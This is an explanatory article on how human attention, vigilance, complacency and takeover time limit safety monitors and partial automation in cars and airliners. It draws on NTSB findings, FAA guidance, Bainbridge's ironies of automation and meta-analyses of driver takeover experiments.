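# How human attention, reaction time and workload limit the design of safety monitors in cars and aircraft

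## What is a person asked to do when a car or aircraft mostly runs itself?

Many cars can now steer within a lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, and airliners fly most of a normal flight on autopilot. In both cases a person remains responsible for the vehicle and has to step in when the automation fails or meets a situation it cannot handle. That person, the operator, may be a driver, a pilot or someone at a remote desk. The operator's work has shifted from controlling the vehicle to supervising it, with fewer small corrections to the wheel or control column and more watching, checking and waiting.

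Safety monitors support this arrangement by watching the automation, the surroundings or the operator, and warning or intervening when something is wrong. Most of them still depend on a person at some point, so human attention and reaction time limit what they can achieve. Research on these limits belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people perceive, think and act when they use technology.

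### Supervising a car

Ford's BlueCruise is an ordinary example. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the version in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). On certain mapped highways, the driver can let go of the wheel at up to 80 mph. The car stays in the centre of its lane, holds the speed the driver has set and slows behind slower traffic. The driver must still watch the road, spot hazards and take over when the system fails.

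Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The driver is therefore responsible for avoiding a broken-down car in the lane, although the owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit. In early 2024, two Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, and three people died. The NTSB found no record of braking or steering, by driver or car, before either impact.

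BlueCruise is a Level 2 system. The term comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in which the engineering standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the system controls both steering and speed. The driver detects and responds to objects and events, and supervises the system throughout.

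At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task, but only under limited conditions, such as slow traffic on certain motorways. The person in the driver's seat no longer has to supervise and may look away. Reuters' *GM, Honda Among Automakers Pushing Toward Level 3 Eyes-Off Driving* (2026) gives texting and laptop work as examples of what the person may do instead. The person must still be able to drive and must respond to a takeover request, the signal to resume manual control.

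SAE International calls this state "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring by comparing it to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can do without having watched the alarm. Receptivity also covers failures that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a tyre blowing out, even if the car issues no request to take over. Level 4 does not require a receptive person, because the system can carry out a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping on the hard shoulder, if nobody takes over. Some Level 3 systems can do this in limited conditions, but the definition of Level 3 does not require it.

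A Level 3 car therefore has to detect that it is reaching its limits early enough for somebody to return to driving. The SAE standard uses the phrase "within sufficient time" for this request but gives no figure. In one of its examples, the car drives on "for several seconds" while slowing down. The standard defines terms and imposes no requirements, so the number has to come from experiments with drivers. The levels also describe the role that the design assigns to a person, not what that person actually does, so a driver who ignores the road is still the driver in SAE's terms.

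Carmakers disagree about whether Level 3 is worth building. Dealership Guy's *Eyes-off driving dreams are getting a reality check for several major automakers* (2026), a February trade newsletter report, says that Mercedes-Benz is discontinuing its US system and BMW is removing its own from the 7 Series, while Ford plans an eyes-off system for 2027 and General Motors plans one for 2028. BMW's newer Level 2 system allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of the cost of its former Level 3 system, according to S&P Global Mobility (2026). Mercedes has also turned to Level 2. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* describes a November 2026 demonstration in San Francisco of a system that drives from one address to another while the driver keeps watch. Selected owners in California get early access in December 2026.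 At BMW and Mercedes, the car is taking over more of the driving, but the driver is still fully responsible for watching the road.

### Supervising an airliner

An airliner's two pilots divide the work in a way that has no counterpart in a car. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), one is the "pilot flying" and the other the "pilot monitoring" at every moment of the flight. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring follows the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. Engaging the autopilot changes neither role. Under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), the pilot flying is always controlling the aircraft, even when the automation is on, and both pilots must know the intended path and be able to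 fly it by hand.

During a routine descent on autopilot, the pilot flying selects a new altitude, and both pilots check the flight mode annunciator, which displays the functions the automation is using to guide the aircraft. They then watch whether the aircraft behaves accordingly. On the approach, the pilot monitoring sees that the aircraft is slightly above the correct slope and calls "one dot high" (a dot is a mark on the instrument's scale). The pilot flying answers "correcting" and brings the aircraft back to the slope. If two such calls in a row get no response, the FAA suggests that the pilot monitoring announce a takeover, abandon the approach and climb away.

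Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". The FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003) changed the term to "pilot monitoring" because crew studies and accident data had pointed to the importance of that pilot's monitoring. An advisory committee to the FAA later listed Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214 as leading examples of accidents in which poor monitoring played a part. In such accidents, two trained people failed to observe and respond to a critical change in the aircraft's path. A driver does both pilots' jobs alone, usually with much less training.

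### Three kinds of safety monitor

The Mach-E has all three kinds of monitor relevant here. Its forward collision warning monitors the road and alerts the driver with chimes and a display, but it can prevent a crash only if the driver notices the alert, understands it and acts. The driver monitoring system uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's gaze and head position, and issues an alert when the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds. It is meant to keep the driver available to avoid hazards, which it cannot do itself. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes itself when the driver responds too weakly or not at all.

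SAE International does not count collision warnings or emergency braking towards a car's automation level, because they do not perform the driving task on a sustained basis and so do not change the driver's role.

A safety monitor generally needs more certainty to act than to warn, because a false warning annoys the driver, while a false emergency stop can cause a crash. In the Mach-E, radar alone can trigger a collision warning for a moving object, but emergency braking needs high confidence from radar and camera combined. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. Emergency braking, which does not need the driver to respond, was therefore at its weakest in the two fatal crashes, in which the drivers did not respond.

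### From fault to recovery

When a warning system works as intended, the machine detects a fault or hazard and alerts the operator. The operator notices the alert, understands what is wrong, decides what to do and acts. The vehicle then responds.

Let *T* be the time from the start of the problem to the moment after which nobody can avoid harm. Detection and alerting use up the first part of it. What remains is the time budget, *B*:

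$$B = T - t_{detect} - t_{alert}$$

The other steps have to fit inside it:

$$t_{notice} + t_{understand} + t_{decide} + t_{act} + t_{vehicle} \leq B$$

The last term is the lag between when the operator moves a control and when it takes effect, such as the time brake pressure takes to build. The end of the budget already allows for the distance the car then needs to stop.

In an invented case, a car travels at 75 mph towards a stopped vehicle, and its sensors trigger a warning at 150 metres. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 80 metres to stop, so the driver must start braking within 70 metres, or about 2.1 seconds. At 45 mph the same warning leaves 6 seconds, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed and is now only about 29 metres. One of the two Mach-Es was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB concluded that at the posted limit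 its collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash.

Each human term varies from person to person and from day to day in the same person, and the slowest cases may include people who never respond at all. The designer therefore needs to know the probability that the whole sum exceeds *B*, because the average response can fit within the budget even when one driver in twenty responds too late. The terms also tend to rise together, since a driver who was looking at a phone will be late to notice the alert and then slow to work out what it means. Treating the steps as independent would make very slow responses look rarer than they are.

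Boeing designed the 737 MAX on the assumption that pilots would respond to system alerts within 3 seconds. After two of the aircraft crashed, Mica Endsley testified to the US Congress for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (Endsley, 2019, *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*). She objected that people have to notice and interpret an alert, and often look for confirmation, before they act. How long they take depends on how prominent the alert is, whether it is consistent with other instruments and what past experience they have had with it.

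Sometimes the machine doesn't detect a problem and gives no warning, so the operator has to discover it unaided. This is normal at Level 2 for anything outside the system's abilities.

Workload, the share of a person's limited mental capacity that their tasks take up, can lengthen or shorten these times. Too much workload leaves little capacity for new information, while too little, called underload, lets attention drift. The FAA notes that pilots' monitoring lapses in quiet periods as well as busy ones. Endsley points out that automation can worsen both extremes because it removes work from quiet periods and adds work when a route changes or a fault appears.

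Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In an automated vehicle, the operator must understand the automation as well as the vehicle and its surroundings. An operator who has lost this awareness is "out of the loop" and must regain it before making a sound decision, so most of the delay is time spent understanding the situation.

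### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervision should be harder than it looks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about industrial process plants. She argued that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. But they cannot automate everything, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, for which the designer may have provided little support.

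Usually the operator must check that the automation is working and take over when it is not. Taking over needs manual skill, which fades without use. In industrial plants, experienced operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and leave it swinging around the target. An expert who has since only watched the automation may perform like a beginner. Taking over also needs more skill than normal operation, because something has usually already gone wrong.

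Knowledge also suffers, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need a current picture of the process's state, which takes time to form. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has to act at once has little information to go on.

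Checking the computer's decisions is also hard. People struggle to watch for rare events over long periods, and designers often install the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The person then cannot verify its decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Her remedies apply the time condition above to factories, and they depend on how quickly a failure develops. If a process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut the process down. For somewhat faster failures, well-rehearsed responses can give the person more time. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. She concluded that if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

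Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and reports no experiment of her own, and the plants she discusses differ from cars. Most drivers still drive manually some of the time, so their skills may fade less than those of a full-time plant supervisor, but they have seconds to respond where a plant operator may have minutes. According to Endsley, later research has supported the general point that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to know what they need to know when they must take over. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's idea to training and procedures, which depend on people's ability to adapt but treat variation in how they work as a liability.

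The most successful automated systems, which rarely need the operator to intervene, may require the most training, because ordinary work no longer provides the practice. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator sessions where that was impractical. Airline pilots train in simulators, and the FAA advises airlines to identify suitable occasions for manual flying in normal service. Private drivers have no comparable programme, and those who use a Level 2 system on every commute get less practice at driving manually.

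## Why do people stop watching automation that works well?

Manual practice keeps up an operator's skill, but a skilled operator still has to notice when to intervene. People fail to notice for at least three reasons. They detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, which researchers call the vigilance decrement. They may also become complacent, checking the automation less than its reliability warrants. And someone who only watches a process takes in less about it than someone running it, so even an attentive supervisor can lose track of its state, which is called being out of the loop.

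The vigilance decrement, complacency and failure to understand a display look much the same from outside, because in each case the operator responds late or never, but they need different remedies. A break may restore a tired lookout, but it does little for a driver who has decided that the car can manage while he reads a message, or for a pilot who is looking at the right display and can't explain it. Endsley told Congress that over-trust is one cause of poor vigilance, which groups complacency with the vigilance decrement, although experiments can separate the two.

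### Watching for rare signals

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why people on long watches missed signals. In the clock test, which he reported in 1948, participants spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial and responded whenever it made a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly. An interruption such as a telephone call could restore it. Other researchers have since found this decline in semi-automated train operation, industrial process control and the monitoring of computer networks for intruders.

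A watcher may start to miss more signals because he has become worse at telling a double step from a single one, or because he has learned that nearly every step is ordinary and is less willing to report a doubtful one. Researchers can distinguish the two using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, by counting false alarms as well as misses. Suppose a fresh watcher catches 84% of the signals and wrongly reports 16% of the ordinary steps, and later catches only 73% of the signals. If his false alarms have also dropped, to about 8%, he has become more cautious. If they are still at 16%, his discrimination has got worse. Rest might help if his discrimination has worsened, but a watcher who has become more cautious needs some reason to expect a signal.

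Mackworth's result does not transfer directly to cars. His double step was brief and easy to miss even for someone staring at the dial, whereas a stopped lorry on a clear day is obvious to anyone who looks at it. Whether a driver notices the lorry usually depends more on where they are looking. Dangerous failures are also much rarer than Mackworth's signals. A driver may go months without having to intervene, so a two-hour laboratory session cannot be used to estimate how often that driver would miss a failure.

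### Relying on automation that behaves consistently

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had people supervise automation while doing other work. Forty participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. The share it caught stayed at a constant low or high level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

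After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The comparison was between steady and changing performance, and some of the steady automation was consistently poor, although researchers often cite the result as evidence that reliable automation breeds complacency. Automation that keeps changing gives its supervisor a reason to keep checking, whatever its average quality.

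Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was monitoring. These participants caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. A vigilance decrement would not explain this pattern well, because people who are losing the ability to detect signals should miss them with or without other work. It seems more likely that the busy participants gave their attention to the tasks that appeared to need it.

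Some reduction in monitoring is sensible when automation is reliable. A pilot who checked every dependable gauge once a second would have no time to fly the aircraft. Complacency in the strict sense means checking too little, so to demonstrate it, a researcher would have to work out how much checking is justified by the failure rate and the consequences of a miss. Finding that one group caught fewer failures than another doesn't show whether that group was neglecting its job or dividing its limited attention reasonably.

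People's attention can also drift when they have no second task. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) asked 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots to fly an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a simulator. The pilots averaged about 11,000 hours of flying. They could let the flight computer plan the descent, or work it out and select each altitude themselves. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else, such as what to have for dinner.

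With the higher level of automation, 56% of the pilots' answers were about the wider flight, compared with 29% at the lower level. Automation is supposed to free pilots for this kind of thinking. Unrelated thoughts hardly differed between the two levels, at 18% and 21%, and depended much more on how the flight was going. Pilots who were on course to meet their assigned altitudes and speeds reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time, compared with 7% for pilots who were about to miss them. When pilots were not operating the automation at all, they reported unrelated thoughts 25% of the time.

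The pilots chose their own level of automation, and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower one, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the levels. Pilots may also have under-reported unrelated thoughts because it was awkward to admit to them with the experimenter sitting behind them. Even so, in about one answer in five, these professionals said they were thinking about something other than the flight, although the arrival was busy and they knew they would be asked.

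### Watching without understanding

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, made some or all of the decisions. When the expert system failed, participants with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions on their own. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

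Endsley and Kiris favour the explanation that automation shifts people from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route compares the alternatives and remembers something about each, while someone who only watches the computer choose doesn't need to. This resembles the generation effect in memory experiments, where people remember material they produced themselves better than material they only read.

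Automation can also take away information. Endsley cites fly-by-wire aircraft, in which electronic signals replace the mechanical connection between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. Designers of these aircraft removed, sometimes unintentionally, cues that pilots had used to tell whether a system was working. Better displays can restore such cues, but Endsley considers the loss of engagement from passively monitoring a system harder to overcome, even with good displays and a vigilant operator.

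The experiments do not all agree. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), 30 people worked on a dynamic control task. Awareness tended to be higher with more automation, yet people recovered less well from a breakdown if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. Awareness may have been higher because automation gave people more time to look around, a benefit they lose when a second task takes up that time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the participants in the 1995 experiment also had only one task, and their awareness fell.

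### The lumberjack dispute

Single experiments pointed in different directions, so researchers combined them. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that some of them published in 2014, which covered 18 experiments. The degree of automation (DOA) rises when automation does more of a given job, and also when it moves on to a later kind of job, from gathering information to analysing it, then choosing an action and finally carrying it out. The lumberjack effect is named after a saying about trees, that the higher they are, the harder they fall. It predicts that more automation should improve results while the automation works and make them worse when it breaks down.

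The experiments used very different tasks and measures, so the team compared rankings within each one. They ranked the degrees of automation from least to most, ranked the results, and calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings match perfectly and −1 if one reverses the other. They then averaged tau across the experiments.

| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
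|---|---:|---:|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence on breakdowns is weaker than the evidence on normal running. With more automation, performance after a breakdown got worse in five of the nine experiments, while awareness fell in five of eleven and rose in two. Tau also measures only how consistently the results move in one direction, not how far, so a tau of −0.34 could come from people responding a tenth of a second late or ten seconds late.

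The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. This would matter a great deal for cars, because a forward collision warning only analyses information, while a Level 2 system also chooses actions. The average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments that made this comparison measured it, and the same three researchers ran both. The steeper trade-off is therefore a good hypothesis with very little evidence behind it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports one of the two experiments. In the other, people handled the breakdown worse with more automation although their measured awareness had not changed, which is hard to explain if lost awareness is the cause.

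The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments and experts at the job in only three. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of their control room. Eight crews worked through test procedures for a pressure relief system, by hand and with three degrees of computer support. More automation did not impair the crews' handling of failures or lower their workload, but their situation awareness went up. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

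Jamieson and Skraaning also had a more general reason for doubt. They had argued in an earlier exchange that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind. If the behaviour of a complex plant emerges from interactions that nobody can predict, researchers will learn more by studying such plants directly than by extrapolating from laboratory tasks.

In their reply, Wickens and colleagues made five objections. The most important was that the crews never faced a failure of the automation. In the simulator a valve failed to close, but the software that guided the crews through the procedure kept working. Good support might well help people deal with a faulty valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself fails. The result is still encouraging for the many equipment faults that leave the automation intact.

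They also objected to how the study measured awareness. The crews rated how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews also answered after each scenario, when they had had time to work out what had gone wrong. The criticism is fair, but process control has no well-established measure of awareness, and an alternative would probably have drawn complaints too.

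The study also had only eight crews, so a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning discounted these reports because performance had not changed. Every scenario involved a valve that stayed open, so crews may have been looking for one after the first scenario. Wickens and colleagues say the question remains open for complex workplaces.

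The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. The nuclear crews had a checklist to complete and no competing task. Parasuraman and colleagues also found no complacency when they gave people only the monitoring task. A professional crew working together on one procedure is more likely to stay engaged than an untrained driver who is alone with a phone within reach. The student experiments, though simple, may be a closer comparison for that driver. Airline crews fall somewhere in between. One of the 18 experiments tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers, who did better with an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft while it worked. When the aid was unreliable, they tended to do worse than without it, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

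### Level 2 drivers

Studies of partial automation in cars have produced conflicting results, which led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to carry out a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some earlier studies had found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, and others that workload was about the same as in manual driving. Some had also found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, but this finding was not consistent.

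Average workload may be a poor guide to whether drivers are still watching the automation. A conscientious Level 2 driver watches both the traffic and the automation, which can be as demanding as driving, while a driver who has stopped watching has very little to do. The average across both may look like ordinary driving, even though the second driver is not ready to brake.

Complacency also depends on experience. People trying an unfamiliar system for the first time in a study have had little chance to learn that it usually works, and they know they are being studied. In the flight simulation, complacency took about 20 minutes to appear. A commuter with a Level 2 car has months of uneventful trips to learn from, so a study has to follow the same drivers long enough to see whether their glances change. The NTSB found overreliance on the automation in the San Antonio BlueCruise crash and considered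 it a likely factor in the Philadelphia crash, but fatal crashes can't show how common overreliance is among drivers who don't crash.

### Can an operator be kept engaged?

Bainbridge suggested regular periods of manual control to preserve skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues examined the flying skills of 16 airline pilots in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Manual periods might also help with attention, because they break up a long watch, show the operator the current state of the vehicle, and interrupt the automation's steady behaviour, which encouraged complacency in the 1993 experiment.

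Researchers have studied this mostly as adaptive automation, in which a system moves tasks between person and machine as conditions change. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues examined it as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing drawbacks such as over-reliance and a weaker ability to return to manual control. Johnson (2025) combined studies of adaptive automation and found lower workload and moderate gains in performance.

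Neither gain shows whether people watch better afterwards. To test this, an experiment has to return the task to the automation, let it fail, and compare supervisors who have just had a manual period with those who have not. Lower workload could even be a bad sign if the operator already had too little to do. Manual periods also add transfers of control, and each can cause confusion about who is driving. Airlines can require their pilots to fly manually, but carmakers have no such control over their customers. A car that gave back the steering every 20 minutes would irritate people who bought it to avoid steering, and many would turn the system off.

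Under shared control, person and machine act at the same time. For example, the driver steers while the car adds force at the wheel to guide it towards the centre of the lane. This keeps the driver choosing and carrying out actions, which the 2014 meta-analysis recommends where a return to manual control is a serious concern. The driver has to take a real part in the steering, because someone whose hands rest on a wheel that turns itself is present but doing very little. The meta-analysis also found no safe middle level of automation, because each increase seemed to add some risk when the automation fails. With shared control, the driver gives up some convenience to reduce that risk.

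Another option is to give the operator simpler aids that still work when the more advanced automation fails. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control, with one aid that highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict and a more advanced one that did more of the controller's job. The results suggest that having both can help when the advanced aid fails, as long as the highlighting stays reliable. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on it to show them where to look. A simple aid is therefore useful as a backup only if it fails independently. If a car's warnings and its speed control both depend on one camera, the same glare can disable both, and a driver who has learned to expect a warning won't get one.

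Training can correct false beliefs about what the automation does. Endsley argues that a written description is not enough, and that people need practice in detecting, diagnosing and responding to failures. Experiments partly support her. People are often poor at detecting a system's first failure and better at detecting later ones, so it helps if the first happens in a simulator. The improvement may not last, because a driver who sees three failures in an hour of training and none in the following year has good reason to conclude that failures are rare. Knowledge of the automation also doesn't remove the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth's participants showed even though they knew exactly what they were looking for.

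### When better automation is still safer

If people adjust their attention to the automation, a developer who improves it also changes its supervisor. Let *f* be the rate at which the automation fails in a way that needs a person, and *m* the share of those failures that the person doesn't recover from. The rate of unrecovered failures is then

$$H = f \times m$$

Going from version 1 to version 2 reduces *H* only if

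$$\frac{f_2}{f_1} < \frac{m_1}{m_2}$$

In words, the automation's failures have to shrink by a larger factor than the supervisor's misses grow. The figures below are invented.

| Version | Failures per million hours | Share the supervisor misses | Unrecovered failures per million hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Half the failures, slightly worse supervision | 50 | 15% | 7.5 |
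| Half the failures, much worse supervision | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| A tenth of the failures, poor supervision | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| A twentieth of the failures, no supervision | 5 | 100% | 5 |

Halving the failures makes this system either 25% safer or 50% more dangerous, depending entirely on the person. Testing the software alone would show the same improvement in both cases.

The damage complacency can do is limited, because at worst the supervisor misses every failure. If people initially miss 10% of the automation's failures, then making failures more than ten times rarer makes the person and the automation together safer, even if the person stops watching altogether. If people initially miss only 1%, failures must become more than a hundred times rarer to guarantee the same result. Moderate improvements are therefore most worrying in automation that people already supervise well, which describes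 an airliner better than a car.

The supervisor can also miss a larger share of failures even if their attention hasn't changed. Developers tend to fix common and well-understood failures first, so the remaining ones may be stranger, faster or harder for a person to recognise. Two versions of a system with the same number of failures can require quite different things of the driver.

Putting real numbers into the formula is difficult because the meta-analysis gives only a direction for *m*, not a size. Experiments with many failures per session probably underestimate *m*, since participants come to expect the failures. A realistic test would give each participant one unexpected failure after long, uneventful use, so it would produce only one data point per person. If 10 out of 100 drivers missed the failure, the true share could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%, and the upper figure would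 mean more than three times as many unrecovered failures as the lower. The developer would also have to repeat the test after any substantial update, with drivers who had used the new version long enough to trust it.

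## How long does a driver need to take back control?

A Level 3 driver may stop watching the road, so the car has to give the driver enough time to take back control. Researchers measure takeover time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. If the car makes no request, as often happens at Level 2, they measure from the critical event. The average over a large number of experiments is a little under three seconds. A car designed around that average would request a takeover too late, because some drivers take several times as long and a driver who has just started braking is not yet driving well.

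### A typical experiment

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested the seven-second warning that many later experiments use. Thirty-two BMW employees sat in a full car body on a moving platform, with a motorway projected around them. After a practice drive, they let the car drive itself at up to 120 km/h. The experimenters told them that the automation was flawless and needed no supervision unless it signalled them to take over. To keep the drivers' eyes off the road, the experimenters also gave them a visual search task on a screen, scored to keep them interested.

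After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. At the same moment, the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed a crash blocking the lane. Half the drivers were 5 seconds away from it and half were 7 seconds away. They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty, though they had to check that themselves. The simulator recorded when they looked up, touched the wheel and first acted. To exclude accidental movements, an action counted only if it turned the wheel by at least 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10% of the way down. A second group drove the same road manually, with no warning sound.

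| Average result | 5-second warning | 7-second warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| First braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Peak acceleration combines braking and swerving, and a high value means the tyres are closer to losing their grip. Drivers given 7 seconds' warning acted later than those given 5, but still had more time left for the manoeuvre. They also braked less often and checked their mirrors more. Three drivers in the 5-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a collision even with the longer warning.

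The evidence that a 7-second warning is better than a 5-second one is weaker than its influence suggests. Gold and colleagues analysed only 28 of the automated drives, and peak acceleration did not differ significantly between the two warnings. It did differ significantly between automated and manual driving with both warnings, although the manual groups had only five and eight people. Drivers who had been doing the search task braked and swerved two to three times as hard as people who had been driving all along. Seven seconds was therefore not enough for them to return to normal driving, and Gold and colleagues did not present it as a safe standard.

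"Lead time" is a better name for the 5 or 7 seconds than "time budget", the term researchers usually use, because the period runs until the car would crash at unchanged speed. The time budget ends earlier, at the last moment when the driver can still avoid harm. At 120 km/h a car covers 167 metres in 5 seconds, and braking hard to a stop at 7 m/s² takes about 79 metres. With a lead time of 5 seconds, a driver therefore had to brake within 2.6 seconds to stop in time, and drivers who braked did so after 2.06 seconds on average. With a lead time of 7 seconds, the limit was 4.6 seconds.

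### What speeds drivers up or slows them down

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. To find out what causes the variation, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment and averaged the differences in takeover time.

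| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---:|
| Longer lead time instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Sound instead of a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |
| Vibration instead of a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |
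| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Driver able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |

\* Five or fewer studies.

Looking away delays a driver much less than holding something does. A driver watching a film on the dashboard only has to look up, while a driver with a phone has to find somewhere to put it. Carmakers could reduce the delay by encouraging drivers to use the car's own screen, which can go blank when the car asks them to take over.

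Drivers take one second longer on their first takeover than on their second. Many experiments put each person through several takeovers in an hour and average the results. Those averages probably underestimate the time a private owner needs, because an owner may go for months between requests and will resemble a first-time participant more closely.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time. Mentally demanding tasks, such as remembering a sequence, also had no consistent effect once the analysis accounted for other differences between studies. Zhang and colleagues also found that the average takeover time and its spread rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so whatever slows the typical driver tends to slow the slowest drivers by more.

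### Drivers who are not in a hurry

In most takeover experiments something is blocking the road, but ordinary use should involve many calmer requests, such as when the car is about to leave the motorway. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control with no time pressure, while they were either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the engineering magazine Eureka in *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Those reading were slower than those monitoring, and their times varied more. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, reported that the median time was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer for unhurried drivers than for hurried ones, depending on what they had been doing.

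Takeover time reflects how soon people choose to act as well as how soon they can. A driver who took 25 seconds may have been able to take over sooner but finished reading a paragraph first. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future research separate the two. The slowest average in the meta-analysis, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, while people given 5 seconds take about two. Designers therefore can't set a lead time by measuring how long drivers take and allowing them that much. To learn how much time drivers need, researchers have to vary the lead time and see how well people drive afterwards.

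### Why more time usually helps

A driver with very little time brakes first, because slowing down postpones the decision. With a few more seconds, the driver can look at the road, check the mirrors and choose between stopping and changing lanes. Most of this looking and deciding happens before the first deliberate action, so the recorded takeover time is longer even though the driver is using the time well.

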